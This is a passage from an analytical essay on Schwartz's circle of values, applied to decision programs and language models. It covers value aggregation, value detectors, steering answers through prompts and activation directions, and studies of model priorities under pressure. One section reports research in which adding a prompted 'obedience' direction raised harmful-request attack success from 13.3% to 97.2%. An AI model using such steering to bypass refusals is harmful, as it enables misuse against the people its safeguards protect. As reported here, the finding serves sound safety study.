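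The method also combines people's views about which policies promote which values. No value was relevant to any policy for more than half of the residents, so *p* = 1 produced a table of zeros, as if no policy promoted any value. With *p* = ∞, every entry was 0.5. Only the mean preserved useful information, such as the fact that 45% of residents connected leadership with having the municipality take charge.

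Averaging people's interpretations of a value can also produce one that nobody holds. In *Finding our common moral values*, Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) give the example of two people who both put security first, one of whom thinks it requires widespread gun ownership and the other strict gun control. If they score gun ownership at +1 and −1 for security, the average is 0. The shared value system then puts security first but treats guns as irrelevant to it, which neither person believes. Abia and colleagues recommend combining interpretations only where people's views are fairly similar. They also describe the Lera-Leri group's method as the only one proposed so far for combining value systems, and note that the group didn't study its formal properties, although there is earlier work on the distance formula behind it.

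A compromise between people's priorities may not produce a compromise in their actions. Suppose Mira's father gives self-direction a weight of 0.2, while Mira gives it 0.533. The midpoint is 0.367.

| | Mira's total | Her father's total | Lower of the two | Total with weights halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | **0.527** | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.393 |
| Stay | 0.473 | **0.740** | 0.473 | **0.607** |
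| Defer | 0.500 | 0.500 | **0.500** | 0.500 |

With the halfway weights, the family chooses staying, which is the father's favourite and Mira's last choice. If they instead choose the option whose lower individual total is highest, they choose deferring. Comparing their totals this way assumes that 0.5 means as much to Mira as to her father, which may not be true. Abia and colleagues suggest a related test of a combined value system, based on how closely its decisions match those that people's own value systems would produce.

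### Handing over the choice

A program can also leave the final choice to a person when values conflict. Separate scores make a conflict easy to detect, because one exists whenever no single option scores highest on every value. But a program that used this test alone would interrupt people too often. Suppose a good university in Mira's home town would let her study and help in the shop, with a score of (0.85, 0.85). Leaving still scores slightly higher for self-direction, so the values formally conflict, but her weights, the worst-case rule and the minimum of 0.4 all favour the local university. A better test is whether reasonable rules favour different options. They do with the original three options, because her weights favour leaving and the other two rules favour deferring.

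Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite a system by Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin (2023) that learns to identify dilemmas and settles them using the user's preferences in that context. Their own method asks people questions while it is learning, but the finished policy acts without asking. That may be the only practical arrangement for a car, which can't wait for its passenger to choose between comfort and a pedestrian's safety. Mira has months to decide, so a program advising her should ask her.

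Designers still influence a decision they hand over to a person, because they chose the values and scores. A person who receives twenty requests a day may approve whatever is at the top of the list. It also has to be clear who should decide. If Mira has promised to take over the shop, giving the choice to her alone favors her over her parents.

A program that makes the choice itself can disclose its rule and what would change the result. For Mira, it could report that leaving ranks first if self-direction gets more than half of the weight, and that deferring ranks first if she requires a tradition score of at least 0.4. She could disagree with either condition without understanding the software. Some disclosures will offend people. Displaying a price for a child's life probably would, but hiding the price makes it harder to challenge.

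For public decisions, Lera-Leri and colleagues advise policymakers to plot how the shared value system changes with *p* before choosing *p*. The plot shows them the consequences, but it also lets them pick whichever *p* gives the answer they wanted. In the European data, a minister who preferred permissiveness could choose *p* = 2 and call it a neutral average. It would be safer to agree on the rule before anyone sees the results, and to publish the alternatives afterwards.

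### Whether a choice reveals a common scale

One objection to keeping values separate is that the program has to merge them eventually. If it picks deferring over leaving, it gives up 0.4 in self-direction for 0.4 in tradition, and so treats the gain as worth at least as much as the loss. If it chooses consistently among many options, an observer can rank the options and give each a single number that matches the program's choices. On this view, the program already has a common scale, and the designer would be more honest to state it.

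The objection is right that a working program has a policy on trade-offs and that its designers are responsible for it. But the observer's numbers need not reflect a rate of exchange between values. Under the rule that requires 0.4 on tradition, raising tradition from 0.1 to 0.5 justifies any loss of self-direction, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 justifies none. The numbers summarise the rule's decisions, which were made without them.

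Those who think values can be incommensurable also reply that choosing an option doesn't require judging it better. Mira has to choose by September. If she finds neither leaving nor staying better and then leaves, her choice doesn't show that she ranked leaving above staying, and she could just as reasonably have stayed.

However, choosing without a ranking can leave someone worse off even when each choice is permissible. Suppose Mira has the place abroad with the free bus pass. She gives it up to stay, which is permissible because neither option is better. The university then offers her the place again without the pass, and she accepts, which is permissible for the same reason. She now has a clearly worse option than the one she started with. A program that picked freely among unranked options could make the same mistake many times a day.

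Mira can avoid this by remembering the options she has turned down and refusing anything worse than one of them. A program can do the same by storing a list of rejected options. Its choices will then depend on its past as well as its current options, which a defender of a common scale may find odd, but it won't need a figure for how much independence a family custom is worth.

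## Using the circle of values in language models

So far, a person has had to fill in the table showing how well each of Mira's options serves each value. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce words, could help fill in the table or advise Mira directly. Researchers have used Schwartz's circle to help these models recognise values in text, to steer their answers towards chosen values, and to structure their reasoning before they give a verdict.

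In most of this work, the designer assumes in advance that values form a circle. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), for example, takes 12 pairs of values from opposite sides of the circle and treats each pair as a conflict before any model has answered a question. This is different from finding that values form a circle inside a model that nobody designed to contain one.

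### Recognising values in text

Most value detectors judge each value separately, as if finding tradition in a sentence had no bearing on whether the sentence also expresses self-direction. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, tested whether the circle could improve on this. They used about 74,000 English sentences labelled with Schwartz's 19 values, numbered the values from 0 to 18 in their order round the circle, and spaced them equally. The distance between values *i* and *j* is

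d(i, j) = (2/19) × min(|i − j|, 19 − |i − j|).

Taking the minimum means that steps are counted the shorter way around the circle. Freedom of action, one of the two kinds of self-direction, is number 1 and tradition is number 10, so they are nine steps apart. This gives the largest possible distance, 18/19 or about 0.95. Two values count as opposed if their distance is above 0.75, so each value has four opposites, eight or nine steps away in either direction.

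Spacing the values equally around the circle, which Schwartz's theory doesn't assume, has some doubtful results. For example, it makes tradition an opposite of tolerance, which is part of universalism, although universalism appeared next to the conservation values, which include tradition, on all the maps from 2012.

A language model called DeBERTa, trained on the labelled sentences, first estimates the probability *p* that a sentence expresses each value. Normally, the program reports a value if *p* reaches that value's threshold *t*. Yeste and Rosso instead add a decoder, a final step that compares whole sets of values. Each value contributes a margin to its set's total:

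margin = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(t/(1 − t)).

The margin is positive if *p* is above the threshold. The decoder then adds a small reward for each pair of values within two steps of each other, subtracts 0.2 for each opposed pair, and chooses the set with the highest total.

Suppose the detector assigns a high probability to freedom of action in a sentence, and the threshold for tradition is 0.30. If tradition has a probability of 0.33, its margin is 0.14. The penalty for adding tradition is 0.2, which is larger than the margin, so the decoder leaves it out. With a probability of 0.36, the margin is 0.27 and the decoder reports both values. In effect, the penalty raises the threshold for tradition from 0.30 to about 0.34.

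The next table compares this decoder with versions that used a randomly reordered circle or the pattern of which values appeared together in the training sentences. The figures are averages over five training runs. F1 is averaged over the 19 values, and a lower "circle cost" means the detector's mistakes fit the circle better.

| Ordering used by the decoder | F1 | Circle cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (separate thresholds) | 0.2934 | 0.5634 |
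| Values that appear together in the data | 0.2935 | 0.5628 |
| Random circle | 0.2935 | 0.5625 |
| Schwartz's circle | 0.2943 | 0.5480 |

Only Schwartz's order clearly lowered the circle cost, and its advantage over the other two orders was statistically significant in all five runs. But the circle cost depends on distances round Schwartz's circle, so a decoder that uses those distances has a built-in advantage over one that uses a random order. The decoder changed the answers for only about 2.5% of sentences, and the share of wrongly reported values that were opposed to every correct value fell from 50.9% to 50.7%.

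F1 hardly changed, and it is a fairer test because it doesn't assume that the circle is right. Yeste and Rosso point out that this stability was partly guaranteed, because they only considered settings that kept F1 close to its best level on separate validation data. They also tried training the detector with a penalty for assigning probability to values far from the correct ones on the circle. A random circle worked about as well as Schwartz's, and neither was reliably better than ordinary training.

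### Why one sentence can express both sides

The sentence "Mira gave up the family shop so that she could live as she chose" expresses self-direction, which she attains, and tradition, which she gives up. The people who labelled the data recorded whether a sentence presented each value as attained or constrained, but Yeste and Rosso merged these into a single label for "present". Any sentence about someone sacrificing a value for its opposite is therefore labelled with both. A program that reasons about value conflicts needs to recognise such sentences, but the decoder makes it slightly harder to find both values in them.

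Yeste and Rosso penalise opposed pairs instead of forbidding them because real texts describe conflicts and compromises. Keeping the original labels, which distinguish attained values from constrained ones, might have allowed a better rule. Schwartz claims that a single act can't promote two opposed values, so a detector could accept opposed pairs when one value is attained and the other constrained, and penalise them only when both are attained. But only 6% of the test sentences express more than one value, so a rule about pairs could rarely help.

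An earlier study, *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026), used the circle's broader groups instead of distances. One detector decided whether a sentence expressed a group such as conservation, and a second could report tradition or another value in that group only if the first had accepted the sentence. The first detector can remove the second's mistaken detections, but it can't recover values that the second misses, and it can also reject sentences that the second would have labeled correctly. If the second detector finds half of the sentences about tradition, and the first accepts 80% of those, the combined system finds 40%.

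Filtering by group gave no reliable improvement in Yeste and Rosso's statistical comparisons. For the values associated with growth, F1 was 0.271 with the best group filter and 0.286 without one. Averaging the outputs of several detectors raised F1 to 0.303. Yeste and Rosso ran each supervised system only once and advise caution about differences of one or two points.

Openness to change and conservation were the hardest pair of groups to detect, with F1 scores of 0.34 and 0.50. Openness appeared in only about 8% of sentences, and conservation in 20%. Using the circle doesn't correct this imbalance, which also appeared in de la Cruz Fernández and colleagues' system.

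A designer can also describe the circle to a general language model and ask it to label the sentences. Yeste and Rosso gave Qwen2.5-72B definitions of the 19 values, with or without a description of the circle. F1 was 0.243 with the definitions alone and 0.240 with the circle added. The description included an instruction to avoid opposed values unless a sentence clearly expressed both, but Qwen assigned more values per sentence on average with it, 1.50 instead of 1.07. The trained detector did better than either version, as expected, since it had learned from about 45,000 labelled sentences and Qwen from none.

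### Steering answers towards a value

Other researchers use values to change what a model writes. Value FULCRA (2023) was an early step. Yeste and Rosso describe it as mapping language models' answers to Schwartz's value dimensions. To steer an answer, a designer also needs to measure how strongly it expresses each value.

Researchers often have a language model, called an LLM judge, score other models' answers with a number. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) found such ratings unstable. When several models rated the same texts from −10 to 10, they disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed the value for 48% of the texts. When the models ranked texts against each other instead, the disagreement fell to 29%.

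Kim and colleagues therefore built a database with 10,000 texts for each value. To turn rankings into strengths, they used the formula with which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues related rewards to people's preferences. Under this formula, a judge is very likely to rank a much stronger text above a weaker one. They then found the strengths that best explain all the rankings and converted them to a scale from −10 to 10. To score a new answer, a judge ranks it among five texts of known strength and repeats this three times with different texts.

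The program fits each value's scale separately, so a score of 5 for self-direction isn't equivalent to a 5 for tradition. The scores can still show whether an answer has become more traditional, but a designer can't put them directly into a Choquet integral, which requires comparable scores across values.

Kim and colleagues steered models by telling them to answer as someone who strongly values something (+2), slightly values it (+1), slightly rejects it (−1) or strongly rejects it (−2). They tested ten models on 500 questions and measured the change from each model's usual answer. Grok-4's and Gemma-3's answers changed a lot in both directions, while Phi-4's and Claude-4's changed much less, especially when the models were told to reject a value. Conformity hardly changed in either direction, and hedonism was easier to raise than to lower.

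They then gave the models two values at once. The effects roughly added up when the values were similar, but when the values were opposed, the models tended to favour one at the expense of the other. When told to reject both conformity and hedonism strongly, models often showed a large fall in only one, while the other fell less or rose slightly.

This looks like motivational opposition, but there are other explanations. Instructions barely change conformity even when they target it alone, so a lopsided result for this pair isn't surprising. The question may also force a choice, because an answer about whether Mira should leave can't fully support both leaving and staying, however the two values relate in general. Kim and colleagues tested only two opposed pairs from each theory, too few to compare the amount of trade-off with distance round the circle.

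When an instruction set five values at once, the one set to +2 mostly determined the result. Setting universalism to +2 and benevolence to −2 left benevolence close to neutral. With universalism at +2, conformity could fall even if the instruction asked for slightly more of it. A designer who lists Mira's priorities as instructions therefore can't assume the answer will reflect all of them in proportion.

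Steering did help models predict survey answers. Kim and colleagues used 5% of the data from an American opinion survey to estimate the values of 22 demographic groups, then steered models with the resulting value profiles. Phi-4 predicted a group's most likely answer 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% when given only the group's name. For Qwen3 the figures were 59.1% and 56.6%. Some of the gain may have come from the information about the group's actual answers rather than from expressing it as values.

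### A circle inside the model

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, examined how models produce such answers. As a language model processes text, each layer updates a long list of numbers called activations. Han and colleagues looked for patterns in these numbers that correspond to values:

1. They collected answers to 26,334 questions from real conversations with chatbots, once without any instruction about values and once with an instruction to prioritise a particular value.
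2. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each answer expressed that value.
3. They averaged the activations for answers that expressed the value and subtracted the average for answers that didn't.

The result is a direction, which is a list of changes that would make the activations more like those of answers expressing the value. Each of Schwartz's ten original values has an intrinsic direction, taken from answers given without an instruction, and a prompted direction, taken from answers given with one.

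Adding these directions to the models' activations changed what the models wrote, so the directions aren't just a by-product. When Qwen2.5-7B answered Schwartz's portrait questionnaires in English, adding the intrinsic direction raised the target value's score by an average of 1.86 points on a six-point scale, and adding the prompted direction raised it by 2.44. After the researchers removed the part of each direction that overlapped with the other, the increases fell to 0.23 and 1.31 points.

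The larger remaining effect suggests that an instruction does more than activate a value. The part specific to prompted directions was similar for all ten values, and Han and colleagues link it to obedience. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B harmful requests with instructions to comply, adding this part raised the attacks' success rate from 13.3% to 97.2%. A designer who uses a prompted direction to make answers more traditional may therefore also make the model easier to misuse.

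For each of ten values, Han and colleagues extracted a direction representing the overlap between the intrinsic and prompted directions. They used principal component analysis to map these ten directions along the two dimensions on which they differed most. Those dimensions accounted for 72.5% of the variance, and values from the same group tended to cluster together. The researchers then rotated and resized the map to match Schwartz's circle as closely as possible. The match for the four groups had an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 would be perfect.

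Four points are fairly easy to match by turning and resizing a map. It is better evidence that the ten individual values matched the circle more closely than random arrangements did. The differences between intrinsic and prompted directions did not form a circle, which is also better evidence because it shows that the method doesn't produce a circle from every set of directions.

The circle was found in a model, but the designers supplied the ten values and their definitions, so the analysis could not have discovered an eleventh. The values may also be close together on the map because people write about them in similar words. An answer about caring for a friend and one about caring for refugees will share vocabulary, and the judge may label both as expressing benevolence and universalism.

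Opposite places on the map are harder to interpret. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average of all the directions first, much as centring subtracts a person's average rating, so two values can be on opposite sides of the map even if making an answer express one doesn't make it express the other less. To test for opposition, researchers could add the direction for tradition and measure whether self-direction falls more than unrelated values do. Even a clear fall wouldn't show that the model feels torn as Mira does, because the test only measures how the model writes about values.

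*Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) represents a conflict between two values as the difference between their patterns of activation. If this works, a designer who knows the patterns for tradition, self-direction and privacy doesn't need separate data on every pair. In five models, patterns learned from some pairs helped predict conflicts in other pairs, and combined patterns shifted how Qwen2.5-7B settled trade-offs. But the method failed for some pairs, including some with values that the data connected to few others, so a conflict isn't always predictable from how the model represents each value separately.

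### Prompts that name values before a verdict

A designer can ask a model to consider several values before it decides, instead of steering it towards one. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) compared four kinds of prompt on 12 open models with 3 billion to 123 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The first prompt asked only for a verdict, and the second asked for reasons before the verdict. The third told the model to use Schwartz's values and care ethics, a moral theory based on empathy and responsibilities within relationships. The fourth asked it to reason from basic premises, without a list of values.

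The table gives the average percentage of correct verdicts across the 12 models. The number of test items is in brackets.

| Data | Verdict only | Reasons first | Schwartz and care ethics | Basic premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope (18,387) | 68.5 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
| UniMoral (582) | 63.8 | 65.7 | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| MoralCoT (148) | 58.3 | 61.6 | 63.1 | 67.2 |
| ETHICS, questions about duties (3,536) | 59.1 | 63.5 | 61.4 | 67.7 |

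Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that the Schwartz prompt improved accuracy by 3.7 percentage points compared with asking only for a verdict. But simply asking for reasons improved it by 3.6 points, so naming the values and the theory added almost nothing on average. Reasoning from basic premises improved accuracy by 7.3 points.

Models varied widely around this average. The Schwartz prompt did worse than a plain request for reasons in 18 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, and worse than asking only for a verdict in seven. Compared with plain reasoning, it lowered Qwen 2.5 14B's score on ETHICS from 72.9% to 65.0%, but raised LLaMA-3.3 70B's from 68.8% to 75.9%. Eight of the 18 worse results were on ETHICS, perhaps because its questions test duties and rules, while care ethics directs attention to relationships.

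Chakraborty and colleagues describe one case in which a model gave the right verdict with both simpler prompts but the wrong one with both structured prompts. Its reasons were coherent, but it applied abstract principles too rigidly and neglected practical and personal details. Mira's adviser could make a similar mistake by writing fluently about self-direction and tradition without noticing that her cousin has agreed to run the shop.

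These results provide little evidence about the circle itself. Chakraborty and colleagues always combined a set of values with an ethical theory, so they can't separate the effect of Schwartz's values from that of care ethics. They chose this combination from 32 candidates by testing two of the models on the same four datasets, which may slightly inflate its scores. The tests also measure agreement with an accepted verdict, so the scores would not show if a prompt helped a model recognise what each option would sacrifice without changing its verdict.

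### Training a model to reason through conflicts

Designers can also train a model on examples of reasoning, so that it needs no special prompt. Chakraborty and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.2, their smallest model, on reasoning written by two large models, and its accuracy improved on all three datasets they used for this test.

Reddy and Liu (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Stabilizing Value Conflict Resolution*, trained a model on requests that another language model had written to bring pairs of values, such as autonomy and privacy, into conflict. The pairs didn't come from Schwartz's circle. In one request, the seller of a slow phone charger wants a description as exciting as his competitors' and doesn't want to display the charger's power prominently. Helping him might mean deceiving his customers.

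Three larger models wrote two kinds of example reasoning for each request. The standard kind worked through the conflict without a fixed structure. The other kind had three phases: considering all the competing demands, narrowing the options using principles and trade-offs, and committing to an answer. In the charger example, the three-phase reasoning ends with an appealing description that includes "up to 10W" and makes no false claims about speed.

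Reddy and Liu trained four versions of the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. They used reinforcement learning on all four, with a separate model giving each answer a single number as a reward. Three of the versions first learned from example answers, and for two of those three, the examples included reasoning. The table shows each version's percentage of correct answers on three existing tests.

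| Training before reinforcement learning | Simple moral judgements | Everyday dilemmas | Safety questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 42.3 | 43.7 |
| Example answers only | 29.7 | 43.7 | 48.7 |
| Answers with standard reasoning | 30.3 | 45.7 | 53.7 |
| Answers with three-phase reasoning | 41.7 | 54.3 | 64.0 |

Standard reasoning outperformed example answers alone by no more than the margin of error. Three-phase reasoning scored about 9 to 11 points higher than standard reasoning. Reddy and Liu report that their findings also hold for larger models and another model family.

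Some of the gain may have come from clearer answers. In the test of everyday dilemmas, the model has to say whether an act is wrong or not wrong, and the scoring program searched for one of those phrases. Guessing should be right about half the time if the two answers are equally common, yet three of the four versions scored below 46%. They may often have failed to give a verdict the program could recognise. Three-phase reasoning ends with a commitment, which could make the verdict easier to recognise even if the moral reasoning is no better.

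Reddy and Liu also measured how sharply each model's error rises when its parameters change slightly. A sharp rise suggests unstable training. The value was 4,084 for the version trained only by reinforcement learning, 1,403 with example answers, 1,346 with standard reasoning and 1,218 with three-phase reasoning. They conclude that a single reward is badly suited to resolving value conflicts. But all four versions were trained with a single reward, so the comparison mainly shows that good examples beforehand make training more stable. Testing their conclusion would require a version trained with a separate reward for each value.

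The three phases also do not settle the main moral question. In the second phase, a model advising Mira could apply her ranking, which favours leaving, or a minimum for tradition, which favours deferring. Either would give it a well-organised argument and a firm conclusion, so the people who write the training examples have to choose which principle the examples should use and defend that choice.

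## What language models prioritise when values conflict

A designer who wants a language model to advise Mira needs to know which values the model prioritises, and the answer depends on how the designer tests it. A questionnaire measures the model's stated priorities, such as how highly it rates tradition in general. A forced choice between leaving and staying measures its chosen priorities. The advice it writes for her in its own words shows its enacted priorities, as would its actions if it could reply to the university for her.

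A model's questionnaire ratings, its choices between two options, and its free-form recommendations can all differ. It might rate tradition low in a questionnaire, pick staying when it has only two options, and recommend deferring when it can write freely.

### From invented dilemmas to real ones

*DAILYDILEMMAS* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) is an early test of the priorities models show in their choices. GPT-4 wrote 1,360 everyday dilemmas with two options each and listed the values behind each option. In one, a friend has gone to great trouble to cook you a dish you dislike. Eating it counts towards care and refusing it towards honesty. Six models chose between the options, and the researchers compared how often each value was behind the chosen option and how often it was behind the rejected one. On balance, GPT-4-turbo favoured truthfulness (by 9.4%) and Mixtral-8x7B went against it (by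 9.7%).

These figures depend on GPT-4's labels. A model may choose to eat the dish to avoid wasting food, but the test will still record a choice for care. Chiu and colleagues also checked whether the dilemmas were realistic by comparing some of them with 30 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask others to judge their behaviour. Software picked the three closest dilemmas for each post, and the researchers judged about half of these 90 to be similar to the posts. The roughly 1,270 dilemmas that the software did not pick may be less realistic.

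Later researchers used real problems that people had posted on Reddit. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) gave three models dilemmas from the site. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), Huang, Qin and colleagues took 3,000 posts asking for advice and had two models write actions that served each of Schwartz's ten values. Ten models and 47 people then chose among four actions at a time and also answered the 40-portrait questionnaire.

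The priorities that models and people stated matched poorly with those their choices showed. Across the ten values, the correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. A correlation over ten points is imprecise, so this difference means little. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) lists earlier studies that found similar gaps, and one in which the consistency of a model's values depended strongly on how researchers asked about them.

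The models' choices were almost identical. Every pair correlated at 0.99 or above, and their average choices correlated at 0.99 with the people's. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that training has made models' values converge. It could also mean that some of the options were better advice. If someone asks how to get out of debt, an action written to serve hedonism will usually be a poor one, whatever the reader's values. How often models chose each value would then partly measure how sensible its options were.

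Individual people varied far more, with correlations between pairs of participants ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of that spread is noise, because each person answered only about 110 questions. Still, if models are this uniform, any of them would give Mira and her father advice based on the same priorities, unless Mira and her father described their own priorities.

### From the questionnaire to a dilemma

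Kaicheng Zhang, Jingyi Xiao and colleagues, in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, examined how the priorities of ten models change between settings. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Four of their 12 pairs of opposed values set power or achievement against universalism or benevolence, and the other eight set openness values against conservation values. They left out hedonism against security because they think hedonism conflicts mainly with conformity and tradition. They wrote three templates for each pair, one each for public affairs, working life and personal life, making 36 in all. GPT-4o then turned these templates into 1,440 full questions with different details.

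The neutral questions asked what the people involved should do and why, so a model could suggest a compromise. GPT-4o rated each answer only on the two values in conflict, scoring from 1 to 6 how much the answer's author resembled someone who holds each value as a guiding principle. The researchers centred the ratings, so the results show how a value stands relative to the other nine.

Compared with the questionnaire, tradition and benevolence rose in all ten models (by 0.78 and 0.64 on average), and self-direction rose in eight (by 0.65 on average). Conformity fell in nine models (−0.99), power in nine (−0.38) and universalism in eight (−0.53). Zhang and colleagues describe this as a shift from abstract ideals to practical priorities.

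The questionnaire prompt may also explain the fall in conformity. Each model had to compare a portrait with its own "alignment directives" and the guidelines it was trained to follow. One conformity portrait describes someone who thinks people should do what they are told and follow rules at all times. A model trained to follow instructions can be expected to report a close match, but that match is weak evidence about whether Mira should give way to her neighbours' expectations.

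Tradition has the opposite problem. Only one of its four portraits is about keeping customs in general. Another is about religious faith, and the other two are about modesty and accepting one's lot, which are closer to what Schwartz later classed separately as humility. A model could give these portraits low scores and still give weight to a family's customs in a dilemma. The rise in tradition may therefore come partly from a change in what "tradition" refers to.

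The templates affect the results too. In one, an athlete about to break a record sees a rival collapse, and stopping to help means losing the record. Almost anyone would advise stopping, including people who care a lot about success. With only three templates for each pair, a few lopsided cases like this can lower a value's score considerably.

### Under pressure

Zhang and colleagues also made the conflicts urgent. In a new prompt, they told the model that it had sole authority to act and that any delay would cause total failure, and they required it to choose between two named values without compromise. Compared with the neutral dilemmas, security rose and hedonism fell (−0.47) in all ten models. Achievement rose in nine models (0.39), and stimulation fell in nine (−0.32).

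The table shows the average changes for the three conservation values, with the number of models that moved in that direction.

| | Questionnaire to dilemma | Dilemma to pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Security | No common direction | +0.58 (10 of 10) |
| Conformity | −0.99 (9 of 10) | +0.33 (8 of 10) |
| Tradition | +0.78 (10 of 10) | −0.54 (9 of 10) |

Conformity and tradition share a slice of Schwartz's circle, but they moved in opposite directions both times. The average of the three conservation values rose by only 0.12 under pressure. Openness values such as stimulation and hedonism fell, so a single score running from openness to conservation would have shown a mild shift towards conservation. A designer relying on that score might expect an urgent question to make the model more protective of the shop's customs, but it would probably make the model less protective of them.

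A single self-transcendence score would have a similar problem, since benevolence rose between the questionnaire and the dilemmas while universalism fell.

The average for security also hides large differences. It rose by 1.29 in Qwen3-Max but by only 0.07 in GPT-5.6 Sol.

It is hard to tell what caused these changes, because the pressure prompt added urgency, named the values and removed the option to compromise. Removing compromise could lower tradition's score even if the model's priorities stayed the same. A model that would have told Mira to defer can no longer do so, and if it then picks leaving, its answer contains almost nothing that supports tradition.

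Zhang and colleagues checked their wording by trying milder and stronger versions of the prompt on Qwen3-Max. The patterns of change were similar, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. But all three versions required a choice between two named values, so this test can't separate the effect of urgency from the effect of the forced choice.

Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, provides the missing comparison by keeping the format the same whether the decision was due immediately or in the long term. Lee collected 366,120 forced choices from eight models, about a third between values and the rest between types of evidence or sources. All eight models picked security more often under immediate deadlines, by 2.6 to 21.4 percentage points. Together, the two studies give fairly good evidence that urgency itself moves models towards security. If Mira mentions that the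 university wants an answer tonight, her adviser may give more weight to safety, even though her priorities haven't changed since yesterday.

Training probably affects how models respond to pressure. Zhang and colleagues compared a version of Qwen2.5-32B with one that had received further training to follow instructions. Under pressure, power rose by 2.97 in the version without the further training and by 0.77 in the version with it. Universalism fell by 1.87 in the first and hardly changed in the second. They tested only this pair and present the comparison as exploratory.

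### Roles and criticism

In another condition, Zhang and colleagues gave the model a role on one side of the conflict, such as a security official or a civil-rights activist in a dispute about mass surveillance. They expected a value's score to be highest with a role that favoured it, lower with no role and lowest with a role that favoured the opposing value. This order held for 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value. Four of the seven exceptions involved universalism, which already scored highly without a role.

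Many of the role descriptions state the priority, such as a strategist "focused on maximizing state power". The result therefore mostly shows that models can produce arguments for a priority they are given. Even this ability had limits, as GPT-5.6 Sol's answers scored below its own average for power and hedonism in roles that favoured those values.

The researchers also asked models to discuss the claim that prioritising a particular value causes harm. The judge rated each answer's attitude to the value from −2 to 2. All ten models had negative average ratings for stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, conformity and tradition. None had a negative average for self-direction or universalism. Five had a negative average for security, and five had one for benevolence.

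The models were prompted to give the value's downsides, so a critical answer may only show that the model followed the prompt. The cases where models defended a value anyway are more informative. Suppose Mira asks her adviser what is wrong with putting tradition first, and her father asks what is wrong with putting independence first. This evidence suggests that Mira would probably get the more sympathetic answer.

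### Whether the circle fits models

Because Zhang and colleagues tested only opposed pairs, their results can't show that the circle describes how models handle values.

Any two values will look opposed if a researcher writes a dilemma in which serving one means giving up the other. For example, a model that advises a doctor to stay with her sick brother will score high on benevolence and low on universalism, although these values are neighbours. To find out whether tradition and self-direction are more opposed than benevolence and universalism, a researcher has to test both pairs.

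Ten values make 45 pairs, so the test left out 33. A better test would include all 45, use situations that don't force a trade-off, and rate every answer on all ten values. If Schwartz's circle of values fits language models, the correlation between two values should fall as the distance between them on the circle grows, as Schwartz expects for people.

*Value Faces* (2026) measured correlations between the values expressed in people's conversations. The average correlation fell steadily with the distance between values, from 0.26 for adjacent values to −0.17 for opposed ones. For example, conversations that expressed more stimulation tended to express more hedonism and less conformity. The opposition was weak, but researchers had not designed the situations to make these values conflict.

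*Value Alignment Tax* (2026) measured which values change together when researchers steer a model towards one of them. The calculation did not use the circle, but the most strongly linked values still formed unbroken stretches of it. Han and colleagues also compared all ten values, and found a rough circle in a model's activations. Both results support the view that neighbouring values go together in models. It is less clear whether opposed values work against each other, because neighbouring values can move together without weakening the values opposite them.

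Lee used all 45 pairs of values and argues that models choose most consistently between values that are far apart on the circle, but the examples don't support this. Models were very consistent in choosing between universalism and hedonism, and least consistent between universalism and security. Yet hedonism and security are both three places from universalism, if conformity and tradition count as one place. A simpler explanation is that most of the models ranked universalism and security as their top two values, and hedonism at or near the bottom. Small changes in a story reverse a choice more easily when a model ranks the two values close together.

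### What a forced choice leaves out

Each model in Lee's study wrote its own dilemmas before choosing. This avoids imposing one author's stories on every model, but it means the models answer different questions. Asked for a conflict between tradition and self-direction, one model might write about a forced marriage and another about a family recipe. Lee acknowledges that a model may also write stories that favour the value it usually picks. Outsiders can't check this because the organisation that runs the tests, which Lee founded, doesn't publish the scenarios.

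Lee had each model write five versions of the same conflict. The model chose the same value in all five between 57.4% and 69.2% of the time. This measure is strict, because a model that picked its favoured value 90% of the time, independently in each version, would make the same choice in all five only 59% of the time. Lee also reports that at least three of the five choices agreed in every case, but this is true of any five choices between two options, so it is not evidence of stable preferences.

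The lack of a third option, such as "depends" or "equal preference", is a more basic problem. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, taken from AI companies' published principles. It compared each model's stated ranking with the ranking implied by its choices in dilemmas, and varied whether the model could answer "depends" or "equal preference".

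Allowing these answers only for the stated ranking improved the match considerably. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Allowing them in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models. The same model can therefore look consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers are allowed.

The drop is better read as a sign that many models have no strict order among these values than as proof that they contradicted themselves. Mahajan and colleagues left out all the "depends" and "equal" answers when they calculated the rankings. Some models gave few other answers, so their rankings are mostly noise. Having no strict order may be reasonable, since "depends" is a good answer to whether independence matters more than tradition when the question doesn't mention the shop. Mira might also find leaving and staying on a par,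 and a test with two options would record her as preferring one of them.

In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 3,302 dilemmas, each of which gets harder over five steps. In their illustration, you find a wallet when you badly need money, a stranger claims it, and then he pulls out a knife. The models had access to their earlier choices.

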